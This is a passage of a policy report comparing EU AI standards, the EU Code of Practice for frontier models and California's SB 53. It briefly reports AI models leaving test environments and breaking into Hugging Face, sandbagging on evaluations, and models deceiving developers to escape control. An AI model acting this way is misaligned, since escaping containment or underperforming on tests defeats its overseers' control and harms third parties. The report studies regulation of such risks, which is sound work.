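| When | Published January 2025 | Spring 2025 |
| Method | Public profiles, mostly LinkedIn | Participants' own answers |
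| People counted | 143, out of more than 200 | 146, out of 195 eligible |
| Companies and consultancies | 55% | No comparable figure |
| Academics and think tanks | 16% | Part of a combined majority |
| Civil society | 9% | Part of a combined majority |
| Main weakness | Misses people who don't advertise their role | A quarter of participants didn't answer |

Corporate Europe Observatory couldn't confirm every person's membership, though several insiders told it the list looked accurate. It sees no reason to think some kinds of expert are more likely than others to mention the committee online. It seems to underrate this possible bias, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has much more reason than a civil servant to put JTC 21 on a public profile.

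The questionnaire reached people who never post on LinkedIn, but 49 of the 195 eligible participants didn't reply, and CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 warns that it can't guarantee the answers are representative. If 74 of the 146 respondents, the smallest possible majority, came from outside industry and all 49 non-respondents came from companies, the non-industry share of eligible participants would be 38%. That is an extreme case, but a much smaller imbalance among the non-respondents would be enough to erase a narrow majority.

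Much of the contradiction may depend on how one classifies consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory's four groups leave out 29 of the 143 people it counted. If all 29 worked for public authorities or for themselves, the non-industry share would be 45%. If the 24 consultants had also described themselves as "independents", it would rise to 62%. A self-employed consultant might honestly use that label, but consultants on JTC 21 don't have to say publicly who pays them, so outsiders can't check whether a particular one is independent.

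The Commission has given both accounts of the committee's membership. It told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants", and about a year later it cited the questionnaire to the Ombudsman. By then the membership may have changed, or the Commission may have had better information. It still says it holds no official statistics.

### Why a seat is not the same as influence

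National standards bodies vote on JTC 21's standards, and each takes its position from a "mirror committee" at home. EU law gives four organisations a right to take part on behalf of small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers, but none of them has a vote. In the few countries that publish the membership of their mirror committees, industry has by far the most seats. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats in France, where civil society had 4%. In the Netherlands, industry held 30 of 52 seats. The British committee had 89 members, two of them from civil society. Campaigners could therefore win half the seats in JTC 21's working groups and still have very little say in how the national bodies vote.

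A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, recalled an expert from one company defending a comment by a colleague in another country's delegation. An anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries voice much the same opinion, then realising that they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the position agreed in their own country, but can do so with more or less enthusiasm.

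More than half of the corporate representatives the group identified worked for European companies and fewer than a quarter for American ones, which doesn't fit the picture of an American takeover. The charge that Big Tech dominates therefore rests mainly on interviews with a little over ten people, several of them anonymous, collected by an organisation that campaigns against corporate lobbying. But the named interviewees are credible on the most important point, which is time. Hallensleben, who had no obvious reason to embarrass his own committee, agreed that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit groups, even when those groups use everything they have.

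Time matters because so few people do the writing. An officer of one national committee estimated that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on, say, testing for bias can send it in, and everyone else then spends the following months proposing changes to it. The same would probably happen with a standard for frontier models.

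Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that gathering her side's feedback while also taking part in meetings was a full-time job. Another non-profit expert waited nine months for access to the documents. The EU helps pay for such groups' standards work. According to the European Commission, its grants average €1.37 million a year for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC, and Small Business Standards has received €1.65 million. These sums cover standards of every kind, from lifts to toys, so only a fraction goes to AI.

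Even so, the funding seems to have given these groups more than a token presence. Small Business Standards convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are the subjects of some of the most important standards in the request. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, ETUC leads a task group on widening participation, and ECOS mostly observes. Civil-society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the drafts, but Dornier wanted to see the votes before judging whether their presence had made a difference.

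Giorgi has a more basic objection, which better funding wouldn't resolve. Harmonised standards used to deal with health and safety, and the AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights. Engineers can measure how much force it takes to pull the eye off a teddy bear, but they have no special authority on how often a hiring system may wrongly reject women. Giorgi argues that a legislature shouldn't hand such decisions to private organisations. The Commission answers that the work needs people with technical knowledge of the industry, and that companies are the main users of the standards. Both points are fair, but they justify giving companies a large role in designing the tests much better than they justify giving them a say in how much harm is acceptable. A standard for frontier models would raise the same problem when somebody had to decide how much help with a cyberattack is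 too much.

### Do the drafts belong to the public?

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made the committee's privacy harder to defend. In the first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder sued the supplier of crushed stone used under a Dublin youth centre, blaming the stone for cracks in the floors and ceilings. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. The Court of Justice said it could, because a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private organisation wrote it. It gave weight to the Commission's role in requesting the standard, monitoring the work closely and checking the result.

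Two non-profit groups asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards on toys and on the release of nickel. The Commission refused because the standards were under copyright and on sale. In *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), the Court overturned the refusal. Fortuna (2024) reported for Euronews that the judges found an overriding public interest in disclosure, and that the ruling threatened the lucrative sale of standards, from which standards bodies get part of their income.

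Corporate Europe Observatory based its July 2025 complaint to the European Ombudsman on these two cases. It argued that if harmonised standards are law, the public should be able to see how they are written. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the minutes and working documents. It also asked for rules on balance and conflicts of interest like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission.

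The European Commission's reply of February 2026 distinguishes cited standards from drafts. A draft has no legal effect, so in the Commission's view it isn't part of EU law, and *Public.Resource.Org* doesn't apply to it or to the minutes of the meetings that produced it. The Commission adds that it must refuse to release such papers because doing so would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The expert-group rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that requirement to JTC 21 would exclude everyone who works for a provider of AI systems, and the committee would lose most of its practical knowledge.

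The point about expert groups is valid but limited. A committee can require its members to declare an interest without excluding them for having it, and a published list of employers and clients would answer much of the complaint. The Commission's case is weaker on minutes and affiliations, which it says it doesn't hold. Five officials in the AI Office unit can log in to JTC 21's folders on the standards bodies' platform. The platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so the Commission may well be supervising a lawmaking committee without knowing who its members work for.

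In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the Court had ruled only on finished and approved standards. It had taken no position on the agendas, minutes and lists of participants at issue in the dispute. She asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission had any legal means of making the standards bodies more open.

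The European Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to involve more of civil society. It also reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But the Ombudsman stressed that transparency matters in any procedure for designing measures that implement EU law, and she suggested several ways the Commission could press the standards bodies to be more transparent. Two days later, her office announced the outcome under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

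The Ombudsman's finding clears the Commission's conduct but leaves open whether JTC 21 is balanced, because she supervises EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. Her suggestions are also not binding. The Commission may soon have a better instrument, since it has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology. Parliament and the member states could use the new regulation to require a public list of experts and their employers.

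### How the timetable slipped

The 2023 request gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025, less than two years, to write a set of standards with few precedents. SC 42 had needed more than four years for ISO/IEC 42001 alone. In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the Commission and its Joint Research Centre reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together.

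The new request moved the deadline to August 2026, the month when most of the duties on high-risk systems were due to start. If JTC 21 had delivered everything on the deadline, companies would have had no time to adapt to the standards. In September 2025 the secretariat told national officials to expect the first standards in the second half of 2026.

*AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official standards portal, Portail Qualité, reports the committee's progress as of July. The table compares that progress with the state of the main drafts in February.

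| Standard | Subject | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Failed its enquiry vote | Published |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | With the Commission, before enquiry | Draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | With the Commission, before enquiry | Draft, split into three parts |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Under revision | Draft |
| prEN 18284 | Quality of datasets | Under revision | Draft |

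The drafts on cybersecurity and conformity assessment were also unfinished. JTC 21 had published a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, but the Act doesn't require anyone to employ an ethicist. The Commission still has to assess each standard after it is published, and as of February 2026 it had cited none for the AI Act.

The Council of the EU presentation gives the secretariat's reasons for the delay: the subject was complex and new, consensus took time, and interest in AI had brought in many experts who had never drafted a standard. The last reason is awkward for reformers because the newcomers include people whom campaigners and the Commission had urged to join. A committee that has to teach its members the rules while it works will be slower than one made up of experienced members from large companies. CEN and CENELEC responded by shortening their administrative steps,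 adding staff, and asking national bodies to send better comments.

The legislators eventually postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.

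The Commission's original proposal, of November 2025, would have started the duties only after the Commission had confirmed that standards or other support were available, with a final date in case they never were. Parliament and the Council wisely preferred fixed dates. Under the Commission's plan, any company that wanted the duties to start later would have had a reason to delay the drafting of standards. Some of that incentive remains, because the legislators have now postponed the law once over late standards, and companies may reasonably expect them to do it again.

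For people who might suffer from a faulty high-risk system, the cost is up to sixteen more months without the Act's protection.

### The fallback the Commission hasn't used

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called "common specifications", if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver a standard that does not meet the request or deals poorly with fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard cited in the Official Journal or expected there within a reasonable time. A company that follows the common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as it would from a harmonised standard; otherwise it has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

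CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline, which gave the European Commission a fair case for stepping in, but it set a later deadline instead. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay but had no plans for common specifications. It said it valued standards that reflect the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society, and wanted to keep supporting JTC 21. It added that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

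The Commission has good practical reasons to hold off on writing the rules itself. It would need people to write them, and its review of the drafts already took a dozen officials. Many of the outside experts it would want to consult are busy in JTC 21, and they might stop working there if they thought the Commission was about to replace their text. Guidance is quicker and annoys fewer people, but it doesn't give companies the presumption of conformity.

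Holding back will also make it hard for the Commission to refuse a bad standard, because it will have no text of its own to use instead. Yet the Ombudsman relied on the Commission's review of standards when she cleared the Commission. It was able to reject ISO/IEC 42001 because the Act's duties were still years away and JTC 21 had time to write something else. If the risk-management standard arrives in the autumn of 2027 with serious faults, the Commission will have to choose between citing it anyway, leaving companies without a standard, and asking for another postponement.

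Article 41 also covers the duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, so the Commission could in principle write its own specifications for frontier safety tests, which would be binding in practice. But it can do so only after it has asked the standards bodies for a standard and they have failed to deliver an adequate one, and it has never made such a request for general-purpose models.

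## The European Code of Practice: frontier duties written without a standards body

For general-purpose models, the Commission turned instead to a code of practice, a set of detailed commitments that developers can sign and cite as evidence that they comply with the law. Its original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for these models. Legislators added them in a hurry after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and France, Germany and Italy objected to imposing untested rules. They suggested codes of conduct for the time being, possibly followed by European standards. Negotiators settled on something close to this behind closed doors in the final round of talks.

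A code also suited the schedule. The duties in Article 55 were due to start in August 2025, a year after the Act took effect, and JTC 21 had never come close to producing a standard that quickly.

### What the Code is worth in law

Article 55(2) of the Act lets developers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". Unlike a harmonised standard, the Code doesn't shift the burden of proof onto the regulator. A developer can offer the fact that it followed the Code as evidence, but the AI Office may find that evidence insufficient. The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

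Signing still has practical advantages. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have a lighter administrative burden and more "legal certainty and trust" than developers that prove compliance another way. The Commission plans to check mainly whether signatories keep their commitments, while developers that don't sign can expect more questions. It may also take signatories' commitments into account when it sets a fine.

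Until this year the Commission could also have formally approved the Code and given it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act never explained what this meant, but it might have made the Code the only accepted way to show compliance, even for developers that had refused to sign. The 2026 amendments to the Act removed that power. They also made the Commission responsible for judging whether a code is adequate, which the AI Office and the AI Board had previously done together. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the Board, which represents the member states.

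### Nine months of drafting

The AI Office invited participants in July 2024 and received 427 submissions to its opening consultation. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary, held online at the end of September. The Office had chosen thirteen unpaid independent experts to chair the working groups and write the text. Nine of them wrote the Safety and Security chapter, which covers frontier models, of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter's lead chairs were Matthias Samwald, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

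The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and took written comments on each. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Everyone else could ask for a private meeting, but otherwise met the chairs only in four plenaries, where few people had a chance to speak. Article 56 of the Act gives some support for treating developers differently, because it says the AI Office may invite them "to participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process".

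The final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline but only nine months after the first plenary. SC 42 spent longer than that on just the preliminary work for ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission and the AI Board had declared the Code adequate by 1 August, the day before the duties began.

### How a signatory decides whether a model is safe to release

The Safety and Security chapter sets out a process that starts with a list of possible dangers and ends with a decision about release. Before putting a model on the market, a developer must adopt a general framework for managing risk and then run the full process on that model. Cyberattack is a good example for following the steps because the chapter covers it in some detail.

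The developer first identifies risks, and must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale manipulation; and "cyber offence". The last means enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically or by letting unskilled people do what once required experts. For other dangers, such as those to privacy or elections, the developer decides whether the risk is systemic. It then writes scenarios of how each risk could come about. The number and detail of the scenarios only have to be "appropriate".

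The chapter's requirements for evaluations are more demanding than anything SC 42 has published. Testers must use methods that are at least state of the art and try as hard to elicit dangerous behaviour as the attackers in the scenario would. For a cyberattack, that can mean giving the model hacking tools, retraining it for the task and removing its safeguards. Testers must also guard against a model that recognises the test and deliberately does badly. The chapter gives at least 20 working days as a suitable period for most evaluations, but it doesn't name a test, set a number of attempts or describe the computer network the model should try to break into.

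The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may express the estimate as a probability and a sum of money, or as a single word such as "moderate".

The chapter leaves the most important choice, how much risk is acceptable, almost entirely to the developer. For each of the four compulsory risks, the developer must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It must explain why staying within its limits keeps the risk acceptable, add a safety margin, and hold the model back if the risk is too high. Suppose one developer sets its limit at a model that can break into a small company's network without help, and another at a model that can shut down a national power grid. Both limits are measurable, and the second developer could release a far more dangerous model as long as the AI Office accepted its reasoning.

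If the risk is too high, the developer has to reduce it and assess the model again. The chapter lists possible safeguards, such as filtering what users ask, training the model to refuse and giving access only to vetted customers. The developer chooses which safeguards to use, but they must hold up against people who try to get round them.

The rules on theft are much more precise. A stolen model is dangerous because the thief can strip out its safeguards, so the developer must be able to withstand attackers including a criminal group of about ten experienced hackers with several months, up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure. An appendix lists measures such as multi-factor authentication, background checks and encryption with at least 256-bit security, and the developer may replace a measure with another that achieves the same purpose. The developer need not protect a model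 that is less capable than one anybody can already download.

### Outside testers and reports to the regulator

Under ISO/IEC 42001, auditors examine how a company is managed. The Code also requires independent outsiders to test the model itself before release, with the access, time and information they need to do it properly. The developer can skip this test if its model is no riskier than an earlier one that qualifies as safe, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In the second case, it must treat the missing test as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

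Outside testing continues after release. The developer must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 working days. The evaluators could reveal a bad risk assessment that the AI Office misses, although the developer still writes the criteria for choosing them.

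Developers give the AI Office a detailed report on each model by the time it goes on the market. If the Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 working days later, as long as it sends an interim one first. It doesn't have to wait for the Office's permission to release the model. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months.

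The deadline for first reporting an incident depends on the harm. The developer has two days after learning of its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

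### Who decides what is "appropriate"

The chapter uses "appropriate" throughout, and the glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A developer may satisfy it through "best practice", which the glossary defines as whatever the developers of such models accept as best at the time. For safeguards, then, the industry partly sets its own benchmark. The rule for evaluations is stricter. They must meet the state of the art, which has to go beyond best practice, so a developer can't defend a weak test by showing that all its rivals use it.

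Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. The taskforce and guidance will probably determine much of what "appropriate" means. Even the fairly conventional rules on who inside a company is responsible for risk needed explaining. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) offered a legal interpretation of them and a checklist, more than a year after developers began signing the Code.

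CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was right to call the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Article 55 requires adversarial testing in only a few words, but the chapter explains who should do it, with what access and against what kind of attacker.

### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta and leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, but Article 55 still binds them if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU.

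An earlier version of *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 companies. Eight little-known companies have since left the list and one has joined. The total is a poor measure of the Code's reach because the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Meta and the Chinese developers are among those few, so their absence is a bigger gap than the loss of eight small firms.

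### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Because each developer chooses its own tests and limits, the staff have to work through a different safety argument each time and can't compare every model with one pass mark.

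The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. It also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser. These details come from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers and who had found the Office "very cooperative" before August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests dealt with cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

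By then the Office had a real cyber incident to ask about. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI sent the notification after the blog post, which the five-day limit might well have allowed.

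In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented incidents at AI labs as the first real test of the rules. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. An earlier issue, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), described criticism of the Commission for enforcing the Act slowly and with too few resources.

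Asking questions is a reasonable start for an office that has had its powers for four months. The Commission will face a harder decision if a developer follows the Code, judges its model's risk acceptable by its own criteria, and turns out to be wrong. The Commission could still find a breach of Article 55, because the Code gives no presumption of conformity. If it never does so in such a case, developers will learn that it accepts whatever risk limits they set for themselves.

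### The complaint about energy data

The Ombudsman has also handled a complaint about the Code, separate from her inquiry into JTC 21. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, argued that the Code excuses developers from recording energy data that the Act requires them to keep. He said that an exemption for missing data breaks the law and makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

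The Commission had told Lagodinsky that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that Anjinho asked the Commission why it couldn't assess individual parts, and how it would decide whether to give the Code general validity, as Lagodinsky had suggested. The inquiry opened on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. Before it ended, amendments to the Act had removed the option of general validity.

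Anjinho closed the case in October. The title of her announcement, the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), describes the outcome as encouragement, which the Commission is free to ignore.

Energy use has little to do with catastrophic risk, but the Commission would be in the same position if the safety chapter had a gap. Suppose the rules on external testing turned out to be weaker than Article 55 requires. The Commission can only accept or reject the whole Code, and it would be reluctant to reject it because every signatory relies on it. It could still enforce the Act directly, but a developer would object, with some justification, that the Commission had called the Code adequate.

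### Did the chairs have the right to write it?

The first argument for the Code's legitimacy is that it was drafted openly. Anyone could read the three drafts, hundreds of organisations commented, and the authors' names are on the cover. JTC 21, by contrast, tells its experts not to reveal who the other experts are. The second argument is that the Code's chairs didn't work for the companies they were regulating and could overrule them. A standards committee has to seek consensus, but the chairs could keep a rule that most participants disliked, and they sometimes did.

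That freedom is also what critics mainly object to. The AI Office picked the chairs, most of whom worked at institutions outside the EU. The member states had little part in the drafting, partly because many had not yet set up the authorities that would have sent representatives. Nobody voted on the text, whereas in a standards body a country that dislikes a draft can at least vote against it.

Critics also worried about the companies' influence. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, another campaign group, were complaining to the Ombudsman about conflicts of interest at the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. The developers' own workshops are easier to defend, because developers know their models best and only they have to follow the rules. But meetings with participants continued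 after the March draft, and the public saw no further text until the final one. The chairs have promised not to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's permission. Until then, outsiders comparing the two texts can't tell who asked for which change.

Developers also had influence because they could refuse to sign the Code, an option with no equivalent in a standards committee. A code that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all rejected would have embarrassed the Commission. The Commission could in turn threaten to impose common rules, which Article 56 allowed if no adequate code was ready by August 2025. The final text probably reflects a bargain between the two sides as well as the chairs' own judgement, which makes it hard for voters to know whom to blame for a weak clause. The Commission and the AI Board are most clearly responsible, because they declared the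 Code adequate.

### Should a standards body take over?

The Commission is delaying standards for general-purpose models so that it can test the Code first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. The amended Act's new instruction that the Commission request more standards "without undue delay" covers high-risk systems and products under other EU safety laws, not frontier models.

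| | Code of practice | Harmonised standard from JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Thirteen named experts chosen by the AI Office | Experts sent by national standards bodies, mostly unnamed |
| Who approves it | Commission, advised by the AI Board | National bodies by vote, then the Commission |
| Legal effect | Evidence of compliance | Presumption of conformity |
| Time taken so far | Nine months from the first plenary | More than three years from the request to the first major standard |

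A standard would give countries a vote and developers more certainty. It might also be more exact, because a text that relies on "appropriate" as often as the Code does would fail the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards. JTC 21 would have to specify which tests to run and perhaps what the limits are, which the Code leaves open.

However, JTC 21 might not make those decisions well, because few of the researchers whose job is to test frontier models sit on national standards committees. If the members couldn't agree on a limit, they could require paperwork instead, as SC 42 did with ISO/IEC 42001. This is a serious risk because Article 55(2) lets developers rely on a code only until a standard appears, so a weak standard could replace a stronger Code.

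The presumption of conformity is also more dangerous for frontier models than for toys. If a standard specified a hacking test and models learned to recognise it within a year, a developer could pass the test, claim the presumption and leave the AI Office to prove that the model was unsafe. The Commission could withdraw the standard, but the developer might have released several more models by then. Under the Code, the Office can ask for a better test immediately, because signatories have promised to keep up with the state of the art.

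A sensible request would start with the parts of the Code that are already precise and change slowly, such as protection against theft, the format of model reports and the qualifications of outside testers. The Code leaves room for this because signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions. The request should leave out how much help with a cyberattack is too much, because elected legislators should decide that.

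## California's frontier AI law: safety frameworks written by the developers

California leaves even more to the developers than the European Code does. SB 53 requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. Nobody outside the company has to approve the framework, so the state didn't have to wait for a common text. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

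Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Moses (2026), *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, it would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut them down promptly.

### What a developer must publish

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers of frontier models must still report serious incidents and publish some basic facts about each new model, but they don't need a framework. The definitions don't distinguish between American and foreign companies.

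The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the statute ties to three kinds of model behaviour. The first is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it. The third is escaping the control of the model's developer or user.

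For these risks, the developer must describe how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects the model from theft, manages the model's use inside the company, and takes account of outside standards and best practices. The statute itself does not set capability thresholds or specify tests.

A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined, but it can also change the framework. It must publish any material change within 30 days and give its reasons. Suppose a developer has promised to hold back any model that can break into a small company's network without help, then finds that its next model can. It could raise the threshold, publish a justification and release the model. Journalists and rivals would probably notice, which is some deterrent, but the state would have no obvious ground for a fine.

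The fines are also small. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 gives the maximum as $1 million, and the statute applies that limit to each violation. For the smallest company required to have a framework, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU can fine companies up to 3%.

The best argument for the law is that it produces evidence legislators don't yet have. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that legislating early may entrench a bad rule, while waiting leaves people exposed. Under SB 53, companies design and disclose their own practices, and public bodies then check the companies' claims. The American Enterprise Institute also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments depend on these checks, but most of the information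 still comes from the companies.

### The break-in that nobody had to report

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the incident triggered none of California's disclosure rules. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later.

The statute's definition of a "critical safety incident" helps explain the gap. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a model escapes during testing and steals data, the incident may not count under either rule.

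In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to watch these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, also considers the exclusion of these models a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). An external test standard wouldn't have closed this gap, because the law lacked a duty to report on these models.

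### Which standards can a developer cite?

SB 53 doesn't define "national standards," "international standards" or "industry-consensus best practices," so each developer decides which documents are relevant and can choose from several kinds.

The best-known American AI standard is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, published in January 2023. NIST staff wrote it after holding workshops, releasing two public drafts and receiving about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. Anyone could comment, but nobody outside NIST had a vote. The framework covers all kinds of AI and advises organisations on how to identify, measure and manage risks, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does. It is voluntary guidance, so on a strict definition it might not count as a "national standard".

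NIST has also drafted guidance much closer to the subject of SB 53. The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, published a draft on managing the misuse of powerful models in July 2024 and a second draft in January 2025. Both advised developers to work out how someone might misuse a model, for example in a cyberattack, measure how much the model could help, and have safeguards ready before release. The institute took public comments on both drafts.

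In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and has published comparisons of Chinese and American models. Its own staff decide what to test and how, so the evaluations are useful examples of method, but no outside body has voted on them. The department also told CAISI to guard American technology against what it considers burdensome foreign regulation, so a foreign government may hesitate to treat CAISI's publications as neutral.

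The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to a literal "industry consensus". Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its technical reports cover capability assessments, thresholds, safeguards and outside evaluation. The member companies' specialists know these subjects as well as anyone, but a developer that cites the Forum may be citing advice its own employees helped write.

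| Documents | Who writes them | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's risk framework | NIST staff | Comment on drafts |
| Draft guidance on misuse | US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Comment on drafts |
| CAISI's evaluations of models | CAISI staff | Read the published results |
| Frontier Model Forum reports | Forum staff and member companies | Read the published reports |
| ISO/IEC standards such as 42001 | Experts sent by national bodies | Take part through a national body, which votes |

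Evaluators have begun to write standards too. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* refers to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on the conditions under which outside assessors work. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, plans to use the standard to document the access it had and the restrictions it accepted. A developer could reasonably cite AEF-1 in the part of its framework on outside assessors.

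None of these documents sets a level of hacking ability at which a developer must hold back a model, so a company that follows all of them still has to choose that level itself. ISO/IEC 42001 has the widest formal participation, because countries vote on it, but it contains little on frontier risks. The Forum's reports contain much more, but only its members have a say in them.

### Two companies' thresholds

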